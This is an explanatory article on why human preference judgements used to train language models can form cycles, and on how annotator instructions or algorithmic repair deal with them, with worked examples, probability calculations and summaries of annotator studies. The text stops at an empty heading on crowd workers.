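# Preventing or repairing cycles in human preference data: annotator instructions and algorithmic correction

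## Preference data, orderings and cycles

Preference data records which of several responses to the same prompt people judged better. Language model developers use it to train for qualities that they cannot write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. Most training methods turn these judgements into one numerical score per response, which works only if the judgements form a ranking from best to worst. But people sometimes prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no three scores can reflect all of these preferences.

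Developers can deal with such a loop, or cycle, in two broad ways. They can try to prevent it by writing instructions for the annotators (the people paid or recruited to judge responses) and designing the task so that their answers form a ranking. Or they can collect the judgements without trying to prevent cycles, then use an algorithm to remove the cycles or average them out.

### How annotators produce the data

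The basic unit of preference data is a comparison, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual dataset as a long list of triples, each containing a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Annotators choose under instructions and time pressure and from within a culture, and two reasonable annotators may disagree, so their labels are not ground truth in the way that answers to a mathematics exercise are.

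In the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert says the largest decision in collecting the data is whether to use rankings (relative judgements) or ratings (a separate score for each response). Developers commonly train on relative judgements. Annotators may answer on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, or on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so no tie. Developers often reduce these answers to "A" or "B" before training.

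Projects differ considerably in how many responses they show annotators. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so six for four responses and 36 for nine. Each of the roughly 40,000 samples in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), has just two responses, from two different models. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale with no option for a tie. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset in the same series, annotators rated four responses to each prompt separately instead of comparing them, to limit the workload. The effort of comparing every pair grows with the square of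 the number of responses, while the effort of rating grows only in proportion to it.

### From judgements to a trained model

In the classic method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

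The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no probabilities. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training fits the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice.

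Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It does not skip the scores. In the formulation that Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, set out, the score of a response is

β × [log π(response) − log π₀(response)],

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β a positive constant. A response scores well if training has made it more probable than it was. These scores go into the same Bradley–Terry formula. Reliance on one score per response imposes a complete ranking on the responses by either route, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, observe.

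### Orderings, ties and cycles among three responses

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of moss in a lawn. Response A is a thorough plan, B is a two-line answer, and C is a friendly explanation of why moss grows. An annotator compares all three pairs and prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. These judgements are transitive, meaning that whenever the annotator prefers one response to a second and the second to a third, they also prefer the first to the third. The judgements agree with a single ranking, A then B then C. A ranking that agrees with every comparison is called an ordering.

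A preference graph has one node per response and, for each compared pair, an arrow from the preferred response to the other. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, every arrow points right when the nodes are placed in a row from best to worst. If the annotator instead prefers C to A, the arrows lead from A back to itself (A→B→C→A), which is called a cycle. At least one arrow then points left in any ordering of the nodes.

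A tie is a judgement that neither response is better. Orderings can contain ties, so A and B may share first place with C below them. In the graph, a tie is usually a missing arrow, as in *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A dataset can also contain ties that no annotator chose. In HelpSteer3-Preference, if some annotators slightly prefer one response and others slightly prefer the other, the average can round to zero. Wang and colleagues keep such samples in the published data but exclude them when training reward models.

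Ties can make answers inconsistent without creating a cycle. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C equal, the arrows form no cycle, yet no ordering agrees with all three answers. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) counts the possibilities. Without ties, there are eight ways to answer three comparisons, of which six are orderings and two are cycles, one in each direction. With ties, there are 27 ways, of which only 13 are transitive. Of the other 14, two are the same cycles, and in 12 a tie clashes with a preference. Those 12 are failures only if the tie is a real judgement of equality. If a missing arrow means only "no information", they do no harm, because any graph without a cycle fits at least one ranking.

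### Why no scores fit a cycle

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A has a better than even chance against B exactly when a is larger than b. For the cycle A→B→C→A the scores would have to satisfy

- a > b, because A beats B;
- b > c, because B beats C;
- c > a, because C beats A.

The first two lines imply a > c, which contradicts the third. A fitting procedure will still return three numbers for such data, but they must conflict with at least one of the judgements.

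The argument relies only on the fact that numbers have an order, so it applies to any method that makes its final decision from one number per response, whatever the formula. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes this point about models that score whole rankings at once and systems that score several qualities separately and then add up the results. Some models avoid the problem by not using single scores. For example, the one Zhang and colleagues built gives each response a list of numbers.

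The Bradley–Terry model rules out cycles in the probabilities of preference, but individual answers can still form them. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, gives the exact property, strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, if A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. If someone answers each of the three comparisons once, independently and with those probabilities, the answers form a cycle about one time in eight. So a cycle in raw data may be a chance departure from a valid ranking or a stable pattern that no ranking describes, and a single cycle isn't enough to tell which.

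The converse also holds, so a finite set of judgements can be written as scores exactly when it is complete and transitive. A set is complete when the annotator has judged every pair, with ties allowed. Amidei takes this theorem from measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent comparisons. Each response's score is the number of other responses it beats or ties with. In the transitive moss example, A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0. The count works because, under transitivity, a preferred response beats or ties with every response that its rival beats or ties with. It also beats the rival, so its score is higher. In the cycle, the same count gives each response a score of 1, a three-way tie that contradicts every answer the annotator gave.

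Many sets of scores give the same ordering. Replacing 2, 1 and 0 with 100, 3 and −5 preserves the ordering, because it specifies only which response is better, not by how much.

### Cycles within a person and cycles in a group

The cycle in the moss example is an individual cycle because it occurs within one annotator's comparisons. Cycles can also appear when every annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority judgements form a pooled cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Making the annotators more careful would not remove the cycle, because none of them has made a mistake.

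Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, extended the link between orderings and scores to groups. They require only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever response a majority prefers. If no pair is exactly tied, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority judgements contain no cycle. They also proved that checking triples is enough, because some three responses in any longer cycle also form a cycle. In A→B→C→D→A, for example, either C beats A, and A, B and C form a cycle, or A beats C, and A, C and D do.

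The format of the data can show whether a cycle comes from one annotator's preferences or from pooling several annotators'. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, five designers ranked four designs per prompt, and the majority preferences were checked for cycles. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so any cycle in that data must come from pooling the designers' rankings.

### Why two responses per prompt hide cycles

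A cycle needs at least three responses and three comparisons that link them. If a dataset has two responses per prompt, the preference graph for each prompt has two nodes and at most one arrow. Annotators may disagree about the arrow's direction, but they cannot produce a cycle. HelpSteer3-Preference has two responses per prompt, so it contains no cycle within any prompt, whether or not its annotators have cyclic preferences. The dataset does not show how they would have compared either response with a third.

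Such sparse data is normal in preference training. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses often yield just N/2 comparisons. They contrast this with public chatbot arenas, where people compare whole models. One arena had gathered more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, so a cycle among models could easily show up there. Rankings also hide cycles in an individual's preferences. The 36 comparisons that OpenAI drew from a contractor's ranking of nine responses are transitive because they come from a single ordered list, whatever the contractor would have answered pair by pair. The absence of visible cycles in sparse pairs or rankings is therefore not evidence that people's preferences are transitive.

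The conflict may still reach the reward model, which scores all prompts with the same weights. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean preference data, reports that cycles typically emerge as clusters of inconsistent labels over similar prompts and responses. Counting these as cycles requires treating two different texts as the same response if they are similar enough, which is a looser definition than a cycle among three answers to one prompt.

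### The two remedies

Written instructions tell annotators which criteria to apply, how to trade them off and how to answer. Lambert describes them as intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities, that the buyer and supplier of the data agree on once they have a contract. The priorities can determine which response wins a comparison. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user first while it collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a helpful but risky response could win in the training data and lose in the evaluations. Instructions are meant to prevent cycles by giving each annotator a fixed rule that combines several criteria into one comparison and always yields an ordering. This remedy also includes task design, since an annotator asked for a ranking instead of separate comparisons cannot express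 a cycle.

Repair is any algorithmic step after collection that reverses, deletes or averages comparisons to produce an ordering. In the moss example, deleting the arrow C→A leaves the ordering A, B, C, while deleting A→B leaves B, C, A, so an algorithm needs some rule for choosing between them. In *Voting with the Graph*, which concerns AI models as judges, Liu and colleagues try to keep as many arrows as a single ranking allows and discard the rest. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* pipeline works more locally, correcting labels or giving them less weight where they form cycles that conflict with a reward model checked against human-verified data. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to cyclic comparisons also averages them into one ranking, without a separate repair step.

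## Why judgements form cycles

Whether better instructions can prevent a cycle depends on what caused it. An annotator with a clear preference may pick the wrong response by accident. An annotator without a settled preference may answer according to whatever comes to mind. And a group can produce a cycle even if every member is careful and certain. (A fixed rule for combining several criteria can also produce cycles, without any error or change of mind.)

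### Random error

Suppose an annotator really ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst and compares each pair once. Each answer agrees with this ranking with probability p, independently of the other two. The answers can form a cycle in two ways:

- A over B, B over C, C over A. The first two answers are right and the last is wrong, which has probability p²(1 − p).
- B over A, C over B, A over C. The first two answers are wrong and the last is right, which has probability p(1 − p)².

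The sum is p(1 − p) × [p + (1 − p)], which is just p(1 − p).

If an annotator judges each pair correctly 90% of the time, 9% of triples are cyclic. All three judgements are correct in 0.9³ = 72.9% of triples, so 27.1% contain at least one error, but only about a third of those form a cycle. The rest look like valid rankings. If the correct order is A, B, C, a single mistake about A and B gives B, A, C, and a single mistake about B and C gives A, C, B. A single mistake creates a cycle only if it concerns A and C, the best and worst responses. Three mistakes reverse the ranking to C, B, A, which is still transitive.

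| Chance that each answer is right | Triples with at least one error | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 25% |
| 80% | 48.8% | 16% |
| 90% | 27.1% | 9% |
| 95% | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Judgements without cycles are therefore not necessarily accurate. An annotator who guesses every time still produces an ordering for three triples of responses in four, and one who always picks the longer response never produces a cycle. Errors are more likely to cause cycles in larger sets, because each comparison belongs to several triples. With nine responses there are 84 triples, and an annotator who is right 90% of the time would produce seven or eight cyclic ones on average. But if the only mistake is to swap two neighbours in the true ranking, no cycle appears, however many responses there are.

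The formula also assumes that every comparison is equally hard. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is wide, and the gap between A and C is the widest of the three, so errors are even less likely to produce a cycle. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, an annotator picks the lower-scoring response at least once in 53% of triples, but only about one triple in eight forms a cycle.

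Nobody can observe annotators' accuracy, p, directly, but asking them the same questions twice gives a rough estimate. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If random error explains all of the changes, two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). An agreement rate of 68% then gives p = 0.8, and the expected share of cyclic triples is half the disagreement rate, or 16%. This estimate is crude because it comes from very few people and counts a move to "about the same" as a change. Some people may also really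 have changed their minds.

Better instructions can raise p, but they can't raise it to 1. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with an unstated part in political tweets, gives some idea of the possible gain, though its annotators were classifying arguments rather than choosing between responses. As the researchers refined their guidelines, agreement between annotators rose from 0.018 to 0.454 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sharpest rise came after they also restricted the kind of content that counted, so clearer guidance doesn't explain the whole gain. One annotator's work continued to deteriorate in streaks of consecutive tweets, which looks more like fatigue than a misunderstanding of the guidelines.

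Asking each question several times is the more dependable way to correct random errors. If an annotator is right 90% of the time and answers each question three times, the majority answer is right 97.2% of the time, and the share of cyclic triples falls from 9% to 2.7%. This triples the annotation cost, and it works only if the errors are independent, which they are not when all three answers come from the same stretch of poor judgements.

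### Shifting or absent preferences

A judgement can be an error only if the annotator has a true preference, and they may not have one. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) combines two ideas from the behavioural sciences. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whichever considerations stand out at that moment. For instance, people may choose A over B and then rate B higher, or react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality".

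This could produce a cycle in the example of the user who wants to get rid of moss. When comparing the thorough plan (A) with the two-line answer (B), the annotator thinks about practical steps and ranks the responses A, B, C. When comparing B with the friendly explanation (C), they think about reading time and rank them B, C, A. When comparing C with A, they think about tone and rank them C, A, B. Each ordering is valid, but the resulting choices are A over B, B over C and C over A. An annotator who picks one of these three orderings at random for each comparison would produce cycles in one triple in three on average, compared with one in four from pure guessing.

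Psychologists disagree about how much apparently cyclic choice this explains. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, modelled each person as a mixture of orderings and found that these mixtures fitted the data from many studies designed to provoke cyclic choices. A simple test of such models is to add up the probabilities of the three arrows in A→B→C→A. Any ordering agrees with only one or two of the arrows, so under any mixture of orderings the sum is at most 2. Someone who chose each arrow 90% of the time would reach 2.7 and would have a stable cyclic preference that no mixture can explain.

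Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts this approach with one in which a person keeps the same true preferences throughout a block of questions but makes random errors in answering. Repeating the questions within a session and taking the majority answer will recover those fixed preferences. But if the ordering changes with every choice, the majority combines answers from different orderings and can itself be a cycle. In the moss example, each arrow would match two thirds of the answers, no matter how often the questions were repeated.

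#### Unstable scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the scores an annotator gave to two nearly identical items, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because the paper's own robustness check includes 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, and 55% of those were inconsistent.

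They then took the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all exactly the same. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases into four types:

- *Non-attitudes* (25 cases). One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- *Constructed preferences* (14 cases). An annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. It is reasonable to see such an answer as balanced or as evasive.
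- *Measurement artefacts* (4 cases), where the annotator seems to have misread the response or misunderstood the task. A reply that merely repeated the user's question received 47 and 1.
- *Genuine but unsettled preferences* (1 case). A response that agreed with a political statement about insurrection received 63 and 85.

These labels are interpretations. The researchers based them partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they unsurprisingly labelled every inconsistency over a greeting a non-attitude. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same to an observer. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so the proportions do not apply to annotation in general.

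PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so they used it to test sensitivity to wording instead. Across three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of paired ratings for the reactor prompts and 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, so wording seems to matter much more for some subjects than others.

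Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent PluriHarms annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this filter, they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the variance of a person's ratings within a theme with the variance in random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. Annotators below the median on this measure rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than annotators above it did. But someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme will also have a high variance. The verdict therefore depends on who is on the panel, but the remaining annotators' preferences were not necessarily more genuine. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

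The study supports the premise that people's judgements shift, and such shifts could lead to cycles if the same people compared responses pair by pair. It doesn't measure cycles, because the annotators scored single items, and any one set of scores forms an ordering.

#### Inattention, noise or something else

A simpler explanation is that the annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items, and vary with wording and type of content. The second point is stronger because carelessness alone would not obviously produce different results for reactors and bankers. They cite no figures on attention checks, and by the paper's own coding, four of the 44 PRISM cases look like careless reading or confusion.

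One could also treat the inconsistencies as ordinary noise, which either averages out over many judgements or calls for a richer statistical model, perhaps with a separate error rate for each annotator. The authors accept that such models are possible, and that training on a weak preference can be defensible, for example if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. They object that a single noise term would treat an answer with no information about values the same as an answer that is informative under one particular wording. They add that less consistent annotators tend to give lower harm ratings, so averaging would shift the result instead of cancelling the noise. This last argument relies on the variance measure, so it has the same weakness.

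Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, also distinguishes noise from constructed preferences. Wu argues that aggregation can deal with random noise but not with the structured errors that come from preferences shaped by context. In the experiment, 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the page secretly displayed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. This shows how loosely people hold these choices, but it is weaker evidence that the choices were arbitrary, because the two responses no longer appeared side by side and participants had to remember the text to notice the swap.

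Some judgements are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and later rated some pairs again in reversed order. No repeated rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Similarity is a narrower question than overall quality, which may explain part of the stability. The result also depends on the threshold for consistency, since one point is a quarter of the scale's range and would count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule.

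#### What instructions can do

Instructions probably help most with constructed preferences. If an annotator wavers because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive, the instructions can specify which view to take, so that the judgement no longer depends on the annotator's mood. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that people can learn to judge by a given rule. Participants compared short stretches of driving in a simple game. One rule favoured the stretch with more points, and the other the stretch with better decisions. Training brought people's choices close to whichever rule the researchers wanted, while rewording the question had a less reliable effect. In a new domain, however, people trained on one of the two rules no longer followed it at all, possibly because the task was too tiring.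 Instructions for one kind of prompt may also fail to carry over to another.

Annotators may also welcome the chance to correct themselves. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of consistent choice, including transitivity, they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and then had them choose between lotteries. Many people revised choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. An annotation task could similarly point out a cycle and ask the annotator to reconsider. Lotteries are simpler than AI responses, though, because their odds and prizes are explicit.

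When annotators have non-attitudes, meaning no real preference between the options, instructions can make their answers consistent without giving them a preference. A rule that the shorter of two greetings wins would eliminate the cycles, but the data would then reflect only the rule, not what the annotators value. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding such answers or giving them less weight.

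### Disagreement between annotators

The Condorcet paradox could arise with the responses about moss if three annotators each want something different from them.

| What the annotator values | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical steps | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| A quick read | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| A friendly explanation | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| **Majority** | none | **A**, 2 to 1 | **B**, 2 to 1 | **C**, 2 to 1 |

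With three annotators, only this kind of arrangement produces a cycle. Each of the three majorities needs at least two votes, so the cycle needs at least six. A ranking can agree with at most two of the cycle's three comparisons, so each annotator must supply exactly two votes and disagree with a different comparison. If the annotators picked their rankings at random, the chance of a cycle would be one in 18 (12 of the 216 possible combinations). In a simulation of majority preferences, Liu and colleagues found a similar figure for whole populations, with about 6% of the ways to divide people among the six possible rankings leading to a cycle.

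The chance increases quickly with the number of responses. For n responses and at least three annotators who rank them at random, Liu and colleagues proved that the probability of at least one pooled cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches 1 exponentially fast. A simple argument shows why. Divide the responses into separate groups of three. With three annotators, each group independently has a one in 18 chance of being cyclic, so the chance that none of them is cyclic is (17/18)^(n/3). This gives a probability of at least 16% for nine responses, 44% for 30 and 99.7% for 300. The true probabilities are higher, because the argument ignores all triples that cut across the groups.

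#### How far the result applies

Completely random rankings are unrealistic because they imply that no response is better than any other. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the same kind of bound for the Luce model, in which responses have different weights. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses from the rest in the same way until all are ranked. The proof requires the weights to stay between two fixed positive limits as the number of responses grows, so a large set must contain many responses of nearly equal quality. Cycles are rare when responses differ greatly in quality. The chance that three annotators produce a cycle among three responses is one in 18 if the weights are equal, but about one in 14,000 if they are 100, 10 and 1.

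The size of the panel is a less obvious limitation. Under the Luce model, the chance that an annotator ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of both weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which allows no cycles in the underlying probabilities. For any fixed set of responses with unequal weights, the majorities in a large enough panel will therefore almost certainly follow the weights. The cycles in this version of the theorem arise by chance when a small panel ranks a huge number of responses, so more annotators would help. But in the moss example, if the population really is split evenly between the three rankings in the table, a bigger sample makes the cycle more certain.

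The theorem also assumes that every annotator has a strict ranking of all the responses and forms it independently of the other annotators. The first assumption is generous, since it rules out cycles within one annotator's judgements. The second is doubtful for people who share the same training and instructions. Liu and colleagues also note that annotators usually rank only a few responses. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine for InstructGPT, far too few for the theorem to imply that a cycle is nearly inevitable.

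A single cycle among hundreds of responses may not matter much. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three of four responses form a cycle, but the fourth beats them all and is still clearly the best. They also show that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators under the Luce model, the probability of having one falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

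#### Judging along one line

Nobody in a pooled cycle has made a mistake, so instructions can remove the cycle only by changing how at least one person ranks the responses. Annotators can still disagree about which response is best, as long as their preferences are single-peaked, a weaker form of agreement that the economist Duncan Black identified and named in 1948.

Preferences are single-peaked if one can arrange the responses along a line, such as from shortest to longest, so that every annotator has a favourite point and likes responses less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose B is the shortest response about moss, C is in the middle and A is the longest, and annotators are instructed to judge only whether the amount of detail is right. Someone who wants a lot of detail ranks them A, C, B. Someone who wants very little ranks them B, C, A, and a third person who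 prefers a medium length might rank them C, A, B. The three annotators still have different favourites, but C now beats both A and B by two votes to one, and A beats B by the same margin, so the majorities form the ordering C, A, B.

Majority preferences cannot form a cycle when the three responses fit on a line, because no annotator then ranks the middle response last. If C is the middle response, an annotator who prefers A to C must rank B last. A majority that prefers A to C therefore also prefers A to B and C to B, which gives the ordering A, C, B. The same reasoning applies if a majority prefers B to C. A cycle would require A or B to beat C, but either result produces an ordering. In the table above, each response comes last for one of the annotators, so none can be the middle response and the three don't fit on a line.

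Arranging responses along a single line, such as length, leaves out other qualities, such as accuracy, tone and usefulness. When annotators weigh these qualities differently, there is usually no single line that fits all of their judgements. Instructions can restore one by telling annotators to ignore most of the qualities or by fixing the weights for everyone, but the ordering then partly reflects the choices of whoever wrote the instructions.

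The effect of clearly defining a criterion such as "helpful" depends on why annotators disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the word may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If a cycle arises because people read the word differently, they have been answering different questions, and a clear definition fixes a fault in the task. If they read it the same way but value different things, the definition overrides real opinions. Repeating the questions can't distinguish these cases, because people in both will give the same answers again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same items.

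## Measuring cycles and how common they are

Suppose an annotator compares five responses to the moss question in all ten pairs. Their answers follow the ranking A, B, C, D, E, except that they prefer E to A. How inconsistent these answers look depends on the measure.

### Counting cyclic triples

Five responses contain ten triples. The three that include both A and E are cyclic (A→B→E→A, A→C→E→A and A→D→E→A), and the other seven are transitive.

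There is a shortcut for larger sets. In a transitive triple, exactly one response beats both of the others, while in a cyclic triple none does. A response with s wins beats both of the others in s(s − 1)/2 triples. The number of cyclic triples among n responses is therefore

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all responses.

Here A and B have three wins each, C has two, and D and E have one each, so the count is 10 − (3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 3.

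Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed the standard summary, the coefficient of consistence, in 1940. It compares the count with the largest number of cyclic triples that n responses can form. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give this maximum as n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient is

1 − (cyclic triples / maximum),

so 1 means no cycles and 0 means as many as possible. The maximum for five responses is five, which gives the annotator a coefficient of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

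The coefficient is hard to compare between sets of different sizes. If 9% of triples are cyclic, the coefficient averages 0.91 for sets of three responses, 0.75 for sets of nine, and about 0.64 for very large sets. Someone who guesses every answer would average 0.75 with three responses but 0.3 with nine. The share of cyclic triples is easier to compare because guessing averages 25% at any size.

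The coefficient needs a different maximum number of inconsistent triples when ties are allowed. Among four responses, at most two of the four triples can be inconsistent without ties, but all four can be with ties, according to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017), which extends the coefficient to comparisons that include ties.

Missing comparisons are a bigger obstacle for preference data. If a project collects a random tenth of all pairs, only about one triple in a thousand has all three comparisons. Pokharel and colleagues show that the share of cycles among those complete triples is still an unbiased estimate, as long as the choice of pairs does not depend on the answers. Many projects break this condition, for example by comparing the winner of one pair with the next response.

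### Counting the judgements that must change

Another measure is the smallest number of judgements that would have to change for one ordering to fit them all. In the example this is one, since reversing E over A removes all three cyclic triples. With many responses, this number is harder to compute than the number of cyclic triples, but it is closer to the number of mistakes. If the annotator's one exception had been C over A, there would be one cyclic triple instead of three and the coefficient would be 0.8, but the minimum number of changes would still be one.

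The minimum is also a lower bound on the number of errors, whatever the true ranking is. It can be far below the actual number. If every comparison in the true ranking were reversed, the labels would still form an ordering, so the minimum would be zero.

### Correcting for chance

An annotator who guesses is transitive on 75% of triples without ties and on 13 in 27 (48%) with them, if all answers are equally likely. Amidei proposes correcting for this with the formula behind the kappa statistics that researchers use to measure agreement:

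(observed share of transitive triples − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance).

A score of 1 means every triple is transitive, and 0 means the annotator does no better than guessing. The annotator in the example is transitive on 70% of triples. If the task had no tie option, the score is (0.70 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.2, slightly worse than chance. If the task allowed ties and the annotator never used them, the score for the same answers is (0.70 − 0.48)/0.52 = 0.42.

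The size of that difference is a weakness of the measure, because the annotator gets credit for an option they never used. Amidei considers the score unsuitable for tasks without ties because guessing alone produces such a high rate of transitivity.

### Testing a single annotator

The usual way to check whether an annotator is reliable is to give them some of the same items again later. Amidei recommends checking whether their preferences are transitive instead. This needs no second round, so it costs less and avoids some of the carelessness that comes with a longer task, but it requires the same annotator to compare at least three responses to one prompt.

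A few transitive triples are weak evidence that an annotator isn't guessing. If ties aren't allowed, someone who guesses has a 42% chance of being transitive on three separate triples. It takes 11 separate triples, or 33 comparisons, to bring that chance below 5%. If ties are allowed, five triples are enough.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence than giving the same answers twice. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge that picks a ranking at random and answers every comparison accordingly. Its answers never contain a cycle, but they can change completely the next time. When they had three AI models rank homeless households and emergency patients by priority, Llama's answers were the most transitive, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. Neither measure can detect a judge that is biased in the same way every time.

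Failing the test is ambiguous too. Amidei points out that if a criterion is as vague as "overall quality", an annotator may switch criteria between pairs, and the resulting cycle reflects the task more than the annotator. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) notes that inconsistency is also common when items are nearly alike. A project that dismisses annotators for producing cycles may therefore lose careful people who happened to get difficult pairs.

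A low cycle count doesn't show that scores fit the data well. In simulations for *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), Kendall and Babington Smith's test had limited power to detect a poor fit, because it checks only three items at a time.

### Cycle rates among people

Very few researchers have measured how often people produce cycles when they compare texts or images, and most of them did not use AI responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

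A preference dataset can be large without showing how common human cycles are. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but they tested the transitivity of AI judges, not of the people. Most of the data could not have revealed human cycles because it comes from online forums, where an answer counts as preferred if it has a higher score from readers' votes, and scores always form an ordering.

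#### Trained assessors

The lowest rate of cycles comes from a study of web search, *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008). Six Microsoft employees with experience judging web pages decided which of two pages was more relevant to a query. The study used 51 queries with about 12 pages each and did not allow ties. On average, more than 99% of triples were transitive, and no assessor fell below 98%.

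The design probably helped. The page that won a comparison stayed on the screen for the next one, so assessors could build up a ranking as they went. They could also mark a page as "bad", which removed it from later comparisons.

The assessors agreed with each other much less than with themselves. When one assessor preferred one page of a pair, a second assessor preferred the other about 21% of the time. If random errors had caused all of those reversals, roughly one triple in ten would have been cyclic, by the error calculation above. Fewer than one in a hundred were, so the assessors seem to have held stable but different views of what was relevant.

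#### Crowd workers, with and without ties

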